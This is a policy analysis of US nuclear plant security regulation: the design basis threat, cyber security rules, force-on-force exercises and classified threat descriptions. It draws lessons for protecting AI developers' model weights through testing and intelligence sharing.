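Some sites would no longer have to defend against the DBT. Stores of spent fuel outside an operating reactor's protected area could choose less demanding rules. A reactor could also be exempt from most of the physical security requirements if its operator showed that attackers within the DBT could not release radiation above set limits, even with no guards or staff to stop them. This follows the logic of a performance-based rule, because guards add little to the required protection if the building alone can prevent such a release.

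The proposal would also abolish the minimum of ten armed responders at each plant. Critics had long considered ten too few, while the industry pointed out that plants employed many more. Each site had about 75 guards across all shifts, according to figures the Congressional Research Service gave in 2014. Without a minimum, each operator would work out how many responders it needed to defeat the DBT.

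The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates that its proposals, which also cover drug testing and other matters, would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, almost all of it for the industry. In *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*, the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, argued that the old rules reflected past threats and technologies. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) called the plan an attempt to save reactor owners money and warned that it would make attacks leading to meltdowns more likely to succeed.

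The 2026 proposal's most important change to the division of responsibility is a new role for the police. Operators could rely partly on police or other armed responders from outside the plant to defeat attackers within the DBT, or entirely on them with the commissioners' approval. Kirkham and Kuperman wanted the government to add protection against attackers whom the operator could not stop. The proposal would instead let public forces take over part of the defence that operators already have to provide, and the plant's security would depend on how quickly those forces arrived.

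## How the nuclear cyber security rule describes a hacker

The public text of the American DBT covers hackers in three words, "a cyber attack". The NRC added them in 2007 and issued a separate regulation on computer security, 10 CFR 73.54, two years later. That regulation specifies which computers an operator has to protect and what must not happen to them, but it doesn't describe the attacker any further.

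### How hacking entered the threat description

The NRC's orders after the September 11 attacks already covered computers. The February 2002 order identified weaknesses in plants' computer and communication networks, including modems, which could let an outsider dial in. The April 2003 order, which strengthened the DBT, required operators to deal with additional characteristics of cyber-attacks. The agency kept these requirements out of its published regulations because the details were sensitive, according to its March 2026 guide, *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants*. So outsiders can't tell whether the hacker in the 2003 order is a lone amateur or a professional team.

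The 2009 regulation, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, requires "high assurance" that an operator has adequately protected its computers against cyber-attacks up to and including the DBT. It refers to 10 CFR 73.1 for the DBT, but the only description there is "a cyber attack". The regulation is more specific about effects. Operators have to prevent attacks that would corrupt or reveal data or software, block access to systems, or disturb the operation of equipment. A physical DBT written this way would require operators to stop anyone who might break the cooling pumps, without specifying whether the attackers had bolt cutters or explosives.

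One public clue is that the NRC describes the DBT as focused on non-state attackers. In its 2026 proposal, the agency cites this as a reason to relax the protection of "safeguards information", the category of sensitive documents that includes the 2003 order. Operators currently have to store these documents on computers with no network connection. The proposal would let them view the documents over a network with standard controls for sensitive unclassified information. Foreign intelligence services presumably want to read these documents too, but they are not the DBT's main focus.

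### Why a hacker is hard to specify

Secrecy is only part of the reason the rule describes hackers vaguely. An engineer can plan for "six attackers", because six people can carry only so much and a known number of guards can fight them. A count of hackers is less useful, because one person with the right idea may succeed where ten fail. The IAEA's table lists kinds of computer expertise, but "writing new tools" could describe a student or a government laboratory. RAND's five classes of attacker, devised for AI security, are one attempt at a finer scale.

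Hacking tools also spread more easily than weapons because they can be copied, whereas each group that wants explosives has to obtain its own supply. If a government agency spends two years writing a program that takes over a particular make of pump controller, and the program leaks, a criminal who could not have written it can run it the same day. A DBT that assumed a moderately skilled hacker would then be out of date, even though nobody had become more skilled.

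A hacker who finds a flaw in the pump controller might also exploit it at several plants at once, because the flaw exists wherever operators have installed that model. Armed attackers who find a gap in one plant's fence still have to find another gap at the next plant. Hackers can be anywhere in the world, so a government can't limit the description to groups active near its plants.

The NRC also has less evidence about hackers than about armed groups. A separate regulation requires operators to notify the agency of certain cyber-attacks, but by June 2026 no operator had ever made a notification under it, so it has provided no cases for estimating a typical hacker's abilities. The lack of notifications doesn't show that there were no incidents, because operators had used the general channels for reporting safety and security events instead.

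### From a list of computers to a list of controls

An operator starts by identifying its "critical digital assets", the computers and other digital devices that matter for safety, security or emergency response. These might include a controller that helps shut down the reactor, the computer that unlocks doors for valid badges, and the equipment for calling outside help. Supporting equipment also counts if tampering with it would harm one of these functions.

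Operators and the NRC have disagreed about how long this list should be. In 2010, the commissioners extended the rule to equipment outside the nuclear part of the plant if it had some bearing on radiological safety. The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, petitioned in 2014 for a narrower rule focused on assets that could directly cause core damage or sabotage of spent fuel. The NRC denied the petition in 2021 in its notice *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks*. The broader list costs operators more, but a narrow one could miss computers that help an attacker indirectly, such as those that control alarms.

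The operator then arranges the assets in defensive levels. Sandia National Laboratories' *Design of Defensive Cybersecurity Architectures for Sodium Fast Reactors* (2026) describes the principle as placing systems in security zones according to the importance of their functions. The NRC's main guide for existing plants is Regulatory Guide 5.71, first published as *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities* (2010) and revised in 2023. Its model has five levels, and data can only flow outwards from the two most protected ones.

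A one-way device can enforce this physically, for example with a light transmitter on the inside, a receiver on the outside and no path back. Engineers in the office can then read the reactor's temperature, but a hacker who has taken over the office network can't use the link to send the reactor a command. Operators need separate controls for other routes in, including wireless connections, memory sticks, a technician's laptop and equipment that someone altered before delivery.

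Finally, the operator applies a catalogue of 147 technical, operational and management controls. It also has to plan how to detect an attack, respond to it and restore the affected equipment. It has to evaluate any change to a critical asset before making it.

### Performance or a checklist

The NRC calls 73.54 performance-based, and operators do not have to follow the NRC's guide, but they have made little use of this freedom. Of the 55 operating plants, 54 based their plans on the same template from the Nuclear Energy Institute, and the other used the NRC's guide. Both documents contain the 147 controls. These figures come from the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026).

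The template is attractive to operators because the NRC has already accepted it. An operator that prefers different measures has to show that those measures would stop the hacker described in the DBT. Operators can consult the secret description of that hacker, but even a detailed description would not let them calculate how fast a hacker would progress, the way they can calculate how long it takes to cut through a door.

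At least every two years, or at the interval in its plan, an operator must analyse whether its controls still protect against the DBT. The operator examines a sample of assets and controls, which is closer to an audit than to a simulated attack. The rule is therefore mainly a list of requirements, with protection against the DBT as their stated purpose.

The defensive levels can partly make up for a vague threat description. If no data can enter the inner levels over the network, the hacker's skill at network attacks matters much less. This isolation helps less against an altered spare part, where the attacker's resources still matter.

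The NRC's *Inspection Procedure 71130 Attachment 10 Cybersecurity* (2026) also lets an operator demonstrate performance more directly, by running a realistic test of its network defences while inspectors watch. If the inspectors find the test effective, the inspection takes about 45 hours instead of 70. The test is voluntary, and an operator can choose the longer review of its controls instead.

### What inspectors look at and what they have found

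Inspectors can't examine every device in a week, so they select three critical systems. For safety equipment, they can use an estimate of how much the yearly chance of core damage would rise if a component failed. For example, a controller's failure might raise that chance from 10 in a million to 13 in a million. The increase of 3 in a million exceeds the NRC's threshold of 1 in a million, so the controller counts as significant.

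This calculation doesn't require a description of the hacker, because it measures only the harm from losing the component. But it covers one component at a time. Two controllers might each fall below the threshold because either can take over for the other, yet a hacker who found a flaw in both could disable them together.

Between January 2022 and September 2025, inspectors identified 339 deficiencies, about six per plant, involving 73 different controls. Cyber security produced more findings than any other area of security. The number of findings has fallen since the regular inspections began, but new problems keep appearing at each site.

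Some of the findings may reflect unclear guidance. Operators told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that inspectors judged the same controls differently, and the office's auditors watched an inspection team and an operator disagree about how to evaluate particular controls. The guides list the controls but don't explain how fully an operator should implement them. Operators learn what the NRC expects from unrecorded conversations during inspections and at conferences. After each inspection, NRC staff discuss the findings in an internal forum and may change or overturn them, but the inspection procedure doesn't explain how this process works.

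Prescriptive rules are supposed to leave less room for this kind of dispute, but a rule such as "monitor the network for intrusions" doesn't specify whether a weekly check of the records is enough. That depends partly on how quickly the assumed hacker works, which a list of rules doesn't include.

The auditors nevertheless called the inspection programme fundamentally robust and able to adapt to new threats. By "robust" they meant that it had qualified inspectors, efficient procedures and enough resources. They were judging the programme's organisation, so their verdict is not evidence that a plant would withstand a capable hacker. The programme had weaknesses even by their criteria, as eight of the 24 qualified inspectors had less than a year's experience, and the NRC had never requested the quarterly training sessions included in its contract with outside specialists.

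In 2026, the NRC went from inspecting every two years to every three, and cut the number of outside specialists on each team from two to one. It has also proposed removing roughly 28 of the 147 controls in Regulatory Guide 5.71, to focus on safety and security instead of general good practice with computers. Removing them could free operators' staff for more important work, but it is risky because attackers often start with an ordinary weakness in a less important system.

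### Starting from the consequences

The NRC has written an alternative regulation, 10 CFR 73.110, for plants licensed under its new rules for advanced reactors. Operators still have to protect against cyber-attacks up to the DBT, but how much protection they need depends on the harm an attack could do. eCFR's *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* lists two consequences to prevent: the loss of functions that keep radiation releases below set limits, and the loss of functions needed for physical security.

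In a hypothetical reactor cooled by the natural circulation of air, a hacker who stopped every pump would cause no dangerous release, so the pump controllers would need little protection under this rule. The computer that locks the fuel store might still need strong protection, because opening the store could help thieves. Under 73.54, however, the pump controllers could count as critical just because they belong to a safety system.

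The NRC published draft guidance for the new rule, *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2024), in October 2024 and the final version in March 2026. Both describe a three-tier analysis. Analysts first look at accidents that a cyber-attack could cause and ways it could help intruders enter the plant. They then develop scenarios for the functions an attacker would have to disrupt, and finally work out the technical steps the attacker would take against particular systems. This is closer to the IAEA's method for turning a DBT into attack scenarios than to the older approach of listing assets and applying controls to them. Sandia National Laboratories (2026) describes the change as a move from "asset-focused" to "function-focused" cyber security.

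The new regulation also adds "delay" to the older rule's requirement to detect, respond to and recover from attacks. Delaying intruders gives staff time to stop them before they get from the office network to a controller.

Under the final guide, the operator has not failed if an attack on a supporting system only makes safety equipment switch on as designed, without leading to a release. A hacker could therefore cause an expensive shutdown without defeating the protection that the rule requires.

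The new approach makes better use of limited resources, but the regulation still refers to 10 CFR 73.1 for a description of the attacker. Analysts can more easily work out which sequence of steps would be disastrous than judge whether the hacker described in the DBT could complete it. In June 2026, the NRC proposed extending the approach to applicants for conventional reactors. Its draft guide is *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026).

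### What an AI developer could copy

The order in which the NRC phased in its 2009 rule would suit an AI developer. Operators began by identifying critical systems, separating the network levels, controlling portable devices and protecting the most important equipment. Inspectors did not start checking the full programmes until 2017, and they finished in 2021. A developer could start by isolating a few assets, such as the stored weights of an unreleased model and the keys that decrypt them, before working through a catalogue of controls for the whole company.

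The one-way device is harder for AI developers to adopt. At a reactor, the main danger is a harmful command coming in, so operators can safely let data out. At an AI developer, outgoing data may be stolen model weights. A developer could reverse the device to let training data in but nothing out. This would suit a model in storage or in some kinds of training, but a model in commercial use has to receive questions and return answers. A popular model also runs on many servers, each of which needs access to a copy of the weights, so the developer may have many assets to isolate.

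The rule would also be hard to apply to an AI developer because its systems change so often. The NRC's inspectors reported that most plants' cyber security programmes had not changed much since 2021, which makes it practical to evaluate every modification to a critical asset in advance and to inspect every three years. An AI developer may train several generations of models in three years and change its software every day. It could evaluate in advance only the changes to machines and programs that can access the model weights. But researchers need the weights for training and experiments, so those programs could still include much of the software they change most often.

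## Mock attacks on nuclear plants as a model for testing AI developers

The NRC tests security at nuclear plants through force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attacking force, limited to the capabilities in the DBT, tries to defeat a plant's guards and barriers. The exercises test whether the guards would reach the right door in time, which an inspector may not learn from checking the locks and reading the security plan. The NRC has held them since 1991. In 2005, Congress required them at each plant at least once every three years and told the NRC to simulate the DBT "to the maximum extent practicable". The same law requires the NRC to reduce any conflict of interest that could influence the result.

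### How an exercise works

The attackers try to destroy a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or the spent fuel. For example, if a reactor has two cooling pumps and either one can cool the core, the target set is both pumps, and attackers who destroy only one have failed.

According to a background paper by the NRC, inspectors first spend a week at the plant, where they tour the site, study the guards' strategy and play out attacks on paper. They then write scenarios that probe the plant's apparent weaknesses, and the mock attackers turn each scenario into a detailed plan and rehearse it. The operator has two weeks to write instructions for the controllers, who act as referees. It can also object that a scenario is unrealistic, too vague or beyond the DBT.

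The NRC's *Protecting Our Nation* explains that the exercise requires two shifts of guards. One shift protects the plant as usual while the other fights the mock attackers. Both sides fire blanks, and laser equipment registers the hits. The attackers only simulate explosions, so a controller might let them through a door once they have spent as long there as a real charge would take.

The NRC has used four labels for the result:

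- **Effective:** the guards protect the target set.
- **Marginal:** the attackers destroy part of the target set, but the guards save the rest.
- **Ineffective:** the attackers destroy the whole target set.
- **Indeterminate:** something went wrong, such as a controller's mistake, and nobody can reliably tell who would have won.

Guards can defeat the mock attackers and still get an indeterminate result if they used tactics that were in neither the plant's strategy nor their training. The exercise is meant to test the plan, and improvised tactics that worked once may not work again.

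If an exercise reveals a serious weakness, the operator has to compensate for it before the inspectors leave, for example with extra armed guards, and then fix it permanently. The formal penalty is milder, because the NRC grades security findings from green ("very low" significance) to red, and it graded every ineffective exercise from 2018 to 2025 green. An operator could therefore lose both pumps to the mock attackers and get the same grade as for a minor lapse.

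### The record

By 1998, the NRC had tested security at 57 of the 68 nuclear plants then operating, and at 27 of those 57 the mock attackers did enough simulated damage to cause a meltdown (Lyman 2026, *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*). Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a long-standing critic of the agency, adds that the plants' owners had strengthened their security before the tests.

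Plants have done much better since the NRC relaunched the programme in 2004. In 2012, it carried out 23 inspections, and the mock attackers destroyed or damaged a complete target set in one exercise, according to the Congressional Research Service. The NRC's latest *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* covers 2025, when the agency held 33 exercises at 17 power plants and one fuel factory. Thirty were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. The agency cancelled three more because of bad weather and a government shutdown.

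Between 2018 and 2025, there were eight ineffective exercises, never more than two in a year. The NRC inspects about 55 plants on a three-year cycle, or roughly 18 a year, so about one inspection in 18 included a failure. Lyman puts the current failure rate at 5 to 10% of the plants tested each year and agrees that security has improved significantly. With so few failures, the rise from none in 2024 to two in 2025 could easily be due to chance.

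The comparison with the 1990s is also rough. The attackers in the DBT are stronger now, which makes the improvement more impressive, but the NRC no longer supplies the mock attackers itself.

### How fair is the fight?

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, manages one of the two teams of mock attackers, and two plant owners, Entergy and NextEra, manage the other. Both teams therefore work for organisations that would like the guards to win. To address this, the NRC has its inspectors and special forces advisers supervise the teams, writes the scenarios itself, and provides standard laser equipment. These safeguards make it harder for the attackers to lose on purpose, but can't guarantee that they try their hardest.

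Operators also know in advance when the exercise will take place. This is hard to avoid, because guards with loaded weapons must not mistake a mock attack for a real one. But an operator can use the notice to repair equipment and drill its best people. The exercise then tests the plant at its best, whereas real attackers could choose a night when two cameras are broken. A failure after weeks of preparation is therefore more worrying than a failure in a surprise test.

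The simulation can favour either side. Controllers may have to stop the action for safety, which gives both sides time to think, and some tactics are too difficult to simulate fairly. Guards may also learn to beat the exercise instead of a real attacker, since they face one of the same two teams every three years. Changing the scenarios reduces this problem. The Department of Energy, which tests government nuclear sites, chooses from a catalogue of approved scenarios for each site. This saves work, but guards who train at the same site for years may learn what is in the catalogue.

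Despite these limits, NRC staff say the exercises keep revealing weaknesses they could not see in the plants' documents. For example, inspectors noticed that guards risked shooting each other and advised operators on how guards should move and identify their targets.

### Operators take over the exercises

The nuclear industry has long wanted to run the mock attacks itself. Lyman recounts that the NRC cancelled its programme in 1998 under industry pressure, then restored it after staff leaked their objections to the press. The NRC was about to let operators run their own exercises when the September 11 attacks made weaker security politically unpopular.

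By 2014, the NRC had reduced the number of exercises it ran at each plant from three to two per cycle. In January 2026, it cut the number to one and added a closer inspection of an exercise run by the operator. A month later, the agency's staff asked to go back to two. King (2026) argued in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* that a single exercise may end quickly, test only one narrow line of attack and involve few of the guards.

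The commissioners refused in April 2026. Their decision, set out in *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026), keeps one NRC-run exercise per plant until the current cycle ends in 2028. After that, the operator will conduct one exercise and the NRC will only observe it. The three-year interval has not changed, because the law sets it.

In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Lyman called the new arrangement a "stage-managed event" and argued that it violates Congress's instruction on conflicts of interest. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, replied in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) that the agency would still choose the target. He also expected the scenarios to be more realistic because operators know their own plants best.

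Operators know their plants best, but that knowledge also helps them write scenarios that avoid the plants' weak points. In a background paper, the NRC lists three protections against conflicts of interest: independent attackers, standard equipment and scenarios written by the agency. It acknowledges that exercises run by operators have none of them. The critics have the better argument for now, but the staff must present a plan for the transition by June 2028, and that plan could restore some of this independence.

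The NRC is also dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective". Groom said the labels had encouraged both sides to care about winning instead of learning. According to King's paper, an ineffective exercise would no longer count as a deficiency in itself, and the annual report to Congress would no longer state the outcomes. The figures for 2025 may therefore be the last for a full year. The commissioners also told the staff to adjust the agency's oversight promptly if security got significantly worse. This is harder to do without the labels, because a falling success rate would have been one of the clearest signs of worse security.

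A further change would limit how difficult a scenario can be. The industry is developing a scoring system that adds up the DBT capabilities the attackers use and caps the total. King's paper justifies the limit as keeping scenarios reasonable for a private guard force. But the NRC had already used that criterion to decide how strong the DBT's attackers should be, so the new limit would apply it a second time. The staff admit that people may conclude the exercises no longer test the full DBT.

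### Designing a test for an AI developer

Under the strictest regulatory option that Mitch and colleagues outline, developers of the highest-risk AI models would have to accept realistic tests of their computer networks, a kind of test that nuclear operators can decline. Government teams would run the tests; they could come from the National Security Agency (NSA) or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which already test defence contractors free of charge. The teams would report to the regulator, which would use the results to recommend improvements.

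This would make the testers more independent than either the mock attackers at nuclear plants or the outside firms that some AI developers already hire. But before the first test, a government would have to decide how strong the mock attacker should be, what counts as a pass, and several other points.

Suppose a developer stores an unreleased model's weights in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key on a separate system. A thief needs both, so together they form what nuclear security calls a target set. If the testers obtain the encrypted file but not the key, the result is marginal. A server that runs the model may hold a usable copy of the weights, which would be a target set by itself. The testers should copy a dummy file of the same size, so that the test does not create another copy of the real weights that could be stolen. A test of model tampering would need a different goal,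 such as getting a harmless, marked change to the training data into the finished model unnoticed.

**The attacker's strength.** NSA specialists might have secret tools that the attacker in the threat description would lack. If they use them, the developer can fail the test despite complying with the rule. When the description is of a foreign state, the testers are more likely to be weaker than the attacker. Ten testers working for two months contribute less than two person-years of effort, while the attacker in the draft SL5 standard has the equivalent of 1,000 people, who would contribute 2,000 person-years in two years.

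Controllers can make up some of this difference by giving the testers what a stronger attacker would probably have obtained, such as an account on the company's internal network. Controllers in nuclear exercises do something similar when they open a door after a simulated explosion. But nobody can measure how much access to a company's network a billion dollars would buy. The test would also skip the company's outer defences, so those would need a separate test.

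If a mock attack includes help from an insider, the regulator and the developer would have to agree on the insider's job and on whether the insider is active or passive. A volunteer could play the role, so the testers would not have to tempt a real employee into a crime. The choice of job strongly affects the result. If an ordinary researcher can copy the weights without help, a test with an active insider in that job would end within minutes and show the developer that a single researcher could steal them.

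Breaking into computers without permission is generally a crime, and an AI developer can give testers permission only for its own systems. Mitch and colleagues want testers to also examine the systems a model depends on, some of which belong to cloud companies and other suppliers. A law could require those suppliers to cooperate, or the regulator could sign agreements with them in advance. Otherwise, testers would have to stay out of systems that a real attacker could break into. The rules would also have to protect any customer data the testers came across.

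A computer test has an advantage over a mock battle because nobody will be shot by mistake, so the developer's security staff need not know that a test is under way. But a few controllers must know. They have to distinguish the testers' activity from a real intrusion, which could otherwise go unnoticed during the test, and they need the power to stop the test if it threatens to damage something. They keep the real defence working during the exercise, as the second shift of guards does at a nuclear plant.

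The threat description sets the testers' limits, but the regulator also has to decide how much they can achieve before the developer fails. Suppose the dummy file is two terabytes and the developer has limited its outgoing connection to one megabyte a second. Copying the whole file would take about 23 days. If the security staff notice after three days and cut the connection, the testers have about 13% of it. The developer should probably pass if that fraction is useless to a thief. The regulator has to set the limit before the test, because otherwise the two sides will argue about it afterwards, each with a reason to prefer a different number.

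Mitch and colleagues suggest giving a developer 30 days to correct critical failures and 90 days for moderate ones, with monthly meetings to check progress and penalties for missing the deadline. Thirty days may be reasonable for a permanent repair, but a thief with a fast connection could copy exposed weights in less than an hour. The nuclear practice of requiring temporary protection immediately would suit AI developers better. A developer could disconnect the stored weights or withdraw most employees' access until it has fixed the problem. A second test should then confirm that the repair works. If the weakness is in a widely used product, the regulator would also have to warn other developers, because they may have the same weakness.

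### Why passing proves less than failing

If the testers reach the weights even once without exceeding the agreed limits, they have proved that a real attacker with those capabilities could do it too. The developer can still dispute whether the testers kept to the limits, so the controllers need a complete record of what the testers did and what help they received.

If the testers fail, the defences may be good enough, or the testers may have missed a weakness that someone with more time or a different idea would have found.

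Passing a mock attack is weak evidence of security if the test misses many weaknesses. Suppose that 50 out of 100 developers have a weakness that the specified attacker could exploit, and that the test finds such a weakness 40% of the time. The testers would break into 20 of the vulnerable developers, and the other 30 would pass along with the 50 secure ones. A developer that passed would still have about a 38% chance of being vulnerable (30 of 80), down from 50% before the test. If the test found 90% of weaknesses, that chance would be about 9%.

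Repeating a weak test helps less than one might expect. A second team that also found 40% of weaknesses, independently of the first, would reduce the figure from 38% to about 26%. The same people using the same tools might miss the same weaknesses again.

Mitch and colleagues describe a case of this problem. Companies that handle payment cards use external scanning tools to show that they meet the industry's security standard. Independent evaluations found that some of these tools did not reliably detect known weaknesses, so some companies received certificates while serious problems remained. Skilled human testers should do better than an automatic scanner, but their results still depend on their own ability as well as the company's security.

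Passing a mock attack is stronger evidence of good security at a nuclear plant than at an AI developer, although one exercise still covers only a few of the possible attacks. Engineers at a plant can use the exercise to check their calculations for each route through the building. Nobody can list every route through a large computer network, because some depend on undiscovered flaws in commercial software. The result also stays valid for longer at a plant, because AI developers change their software so often.

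A regulator can learn more from a pass if it records how the testers failed. If the security staff noticed every attempt within an hour, that is good evidence that they would notice a similar attacker. If the testers ran out of time without anyone noticing them, the pass should not reassure the developer.

The regulator could also measure how good the testers are. If the controllers hide ten harmless flaws in the developer's systems beforehand and the testers find four, the test's detection rate is about 40%. The rate for real weaknesses is probably lower, because the controllers can only hide kinds of flaws they have thought of, and the testers are more likely to think of those too.

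## Classified intelligence behind the threat description

Operators, inspectors and mock attackers need to know exactly what the attackers in a DBT can do, but the public American rule describes those attackers only in general terms. The details are in the rule's secret annexes, called "adversary characteristics documents", which the NRC shows only to people with approved access. This arrangement would be harder to use for AI developers, because much of what a government knows about foreign hackers is classified and many of the people who build AI systems come from abroad.

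### What the NRC publishes and what it withholds

Only the public regulation legally binds operators. The adversary characteristics documents, one for sabotage and one for theft, are guidance on how to comply with it. A separate technical document gives the reasons for each characteristic, which come largely from intelligence. When the NRC proposed the current rule in 2005, it listed 13 related documents and withheld five, including these three.

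The legal requirements for the design basis threats of sabotage and theft are the same. Operators have to apply them differently, but the NRC classifies those differences, so the public can't see how the two threats differ.

Because the adversary characteristics documents are only guidance, the NRC can revise them without public comment, as long as the change fits the regulation's wording. It could add or remove a weapon this way, and outsiders might never find out.

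### Who may read the details

Some of the withheld material is classified. The rest is "Safeguards Information", a legal category for sensitive but unclassified details of nuclear security. This category includes alarm layouts, patrol schedules, the arrival times of outside forces and unclassified adversary characteristics documents.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Safeguards Information* limits access to people who need the information for their work, pass an FBI check of criminal records, and are trustworthy and reliable according to a background check or another approved method. In 2005, Congress extended the fingerprinting requirement to more people, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (2006) proposal for new rules on these documents. The section on access doesn't mention citizenship.

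These rules are strict but workable for an ordinary company. Employees have to lock unattended documents in a security container, but they can send them by first-class mail in two sealed envelopes, with nothing on the outer one that reveals the contents.

Outsiders can sometimes see Safeguards Information too. A participant in a formal NRC hearing can request it, and the presiding officer settles any dispute over whether they need it. This could help an expert who is challenging a plant's licence, but it does not cover people who only want to comment on a proposed regulation.

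### How intelligence reaches the operators

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a branch that works with the FBI, the CIA and other agencies. According to the NRC's *Threat Assessment*, last updated in 2020, the branch reports to the commissioners every 12 months on whether the DBTs are still valid. If it receives information that casts serious doubt on them, it tells the commissioners immediately.

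The analysts look for tactics that potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for, rather than trying to imagine every possible attack. They then ask law enforcement and intelligence agencies to comment on their conclusions. If a new tactic could significantly affect a plant's security, the staff can ask the commissioners to consider it for the DBT.

An on-call team also assesses reported threats to nuclear sites and sends advisories to selected operators. It might warn plants on one river about a suspicious boat without changing the DBT for every plant in the country.

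NRC staff also give the agencies technical advice, and they have helped the FBI judge whether people who offered to sell nuclear material were credible.

### What secrecy buys and what it costs

The NRC argued in 2005 that details such as the size of the attacking force or the bombs could substantially help someone plan an attack, since attackers who know what a site is prepared to stop can bring more. Secrecy also lets intelligence agencies contribute what they know without exposing their sources to the public.

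The NRC acknowledged that the public has "a vital stake" in the security of nuclear plants and a right to comment meaningfully on the rules. It tried to balance this against the need for secrecy by publishing the types of attack but not the attackers' specific capabilities.

The Committee to Bridge the Gap petitioned the NRC to make plants prepare for more attackers than had taken part in the September 11 attacks. The NRC received 845 comments on the petition and published replies to the main points, but it refused to compare the group's proposed attacker in detail with the one in its 2003 orders because doing so could compromise security. The campaigners therefore couldn't learn how far apart the two were. Every comment from the industry, whose operators had read the existing requirements, opposed the petition and called those requirements adequate.

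In 2006, GAO criticised the industry's influence on the DBT, and this imbalance makes that influence harder to detect. If an operator persuades the NRC that a weapon is unrealistic, nobody outside the process can argue otherwise.

The prescriptive rules in the IAEA's guide avoid some of these problems, because operators who receive only a list of measures don't need access to intelligence. But an operator who doesn't know the reason for a measure can't propose a cheaper one that works as well. The list may also reveal part of the classified threat description, because an engineer can use the required thickness of a wall to estimate the size of bomb the regulator assumed.

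Hiding the limit would probably achieve less for AI developers than for the nuclear industry. Armed attackers usually get one attempt, but hackers can test a company's defences from abroad for months and learn what works. Secrecy also matters less if the description includes the strongest attackers, as the published draft of the SL5 standard does, because few attackers could exceed the capabilities it describes. Protecting intelligence sources, however, would matter at least as much as it does in the nuclear industry, because the attackers may be professional spies trying to identify those sources.

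### What the American government offers AI developers

Mitch and colleagues asked about intelligence-sharing in their 17 interviews, held between January and March 2025. They report complaints that government information was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that companies faced a confusing number of agencies. One person from the industry said the government shared too much technical data that companies could often get elsewhere, and too few assessments that would help executives make decisions. The evidence for these complaints is thin, since Mitch and colleagues cite only one interview for them, from March 12, 2025.

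The complaint about technical data is still relevant to a DBT. A list of internet addresses that hackers are using can help a security team block an attack today but may be useless next month. An assessment that a foreign state is trying to recruit employees of AI companies could justify years of security spending, and a DBT consists mainly of this longer-lasting kind of information.

Mitch and colleagues recommend two ways for the government to share classified intelligence with AI companies. The first is to give security clearances to selected employees, who could discuss the intelligence in detail. They would need access to a specially secured room. Google already handles classified information, but newer AI companies may lack the facilities. Cleared employees could also tell few of their colleagues what they learned. The second way is to provide a "tearline", a declassified summary that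 leaves out how an agency obtained the information.

A tearline could be used, for example, to warn AI companies about a phishing campaign, in which hackers send deceptive messages to employees. An intelligence agency would write a summary of the campaign, and a lead agency would send it to the companies. Each company would search its systems and report the results, even if it found nothing. The lead agency would remove the companies' names and pass the results to the intelligence agencies, which would give more details to the companies that had seen signs of the attack.

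Rosen and Covino proposed a larger system in *After Mythos*, a 2026 memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. (Mythos is an Anthropic model that the company judged too dangerous to release publicly because of its hacking abilities.) The Office of the Director of National Intelligence would collect information about AI risks and send it to government agencies and companies through channels with suitable levels of classification. The NSA, which already helps defence contractors detect threats, would offer similar help to AI developers and data centres that hold model weights. Participation would be voluntary.

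The government has since adopted parts of this approach, at least on paper. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, gave several agencies 120 days, until early October, to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" sharing threat intelligence and helping to vet staff, so agencies could comply without sharing any intelligence. The memorandum leaves four officials in charge: the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA. They have to coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable", so the memorandum may not resolve complaints about too many agencies being involved.

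A more specific offer concerns distillation, in which someone sends a model large numbers of questions and uses the answers to train a copycat. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported in April that the White House planned to give American AI companies intelligence about these campaigns, including their tactics. Security Management's *Distillation AI Systems* adds that the plan included helping companies coordinate their defences, but the White House did not respond to the magazine's request for more details. Intelligence about distillation would not help a developer much in defending its stored weights, because distillers use the same public service as any other customer.

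One arrangement in American AI policy already resembles the two layers of the nuclear rule. The White House's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses the public term "covered frontier model" for models with advanced hacking abilities. Agencies set the threshold through a classified testing process, and the director of the NSA decides which models exceed it. The government can share its assessments with developers "as appropriate". However, the classified part describes what a model can do, whereas a DBT would describe the people who might steal it. The order also rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence.

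### How two layers could work for a few companies

Suppose a government sets a DBT for four AI developers. An informant then tells an intelligence agency that a foreign service has hidden a flaw in one manufacturer's network switches, the devices that direct data between computers. Following the NRC's practice, the government could divide this information among three documents:

| Document | Who can read it | What it contains |
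|---|---|---|
| Public rule | Everyone | Attackers may have influence over suppliers |
| Protected description | Vetted engineers at the four companies | Attackers control one type of network equipment |
| Classified reasons | A few cleared people at each company and the regulator | The manufacturer's name and how the agency knows |

The protected description leaves out the manufacturer because naming it might alert the foreign service that someone had discovered its operation. But the omission costs the companies money. If a developer has 10,000 switches and 500 are from that manufacturer, an engineer who knows the name can replace just those 500. Without the name, the engineer knows only that some type of equipment is unsafe and has to design a network that stays secure whichever type it is, for example by encrypting the data that passes through all 10,000 switches.

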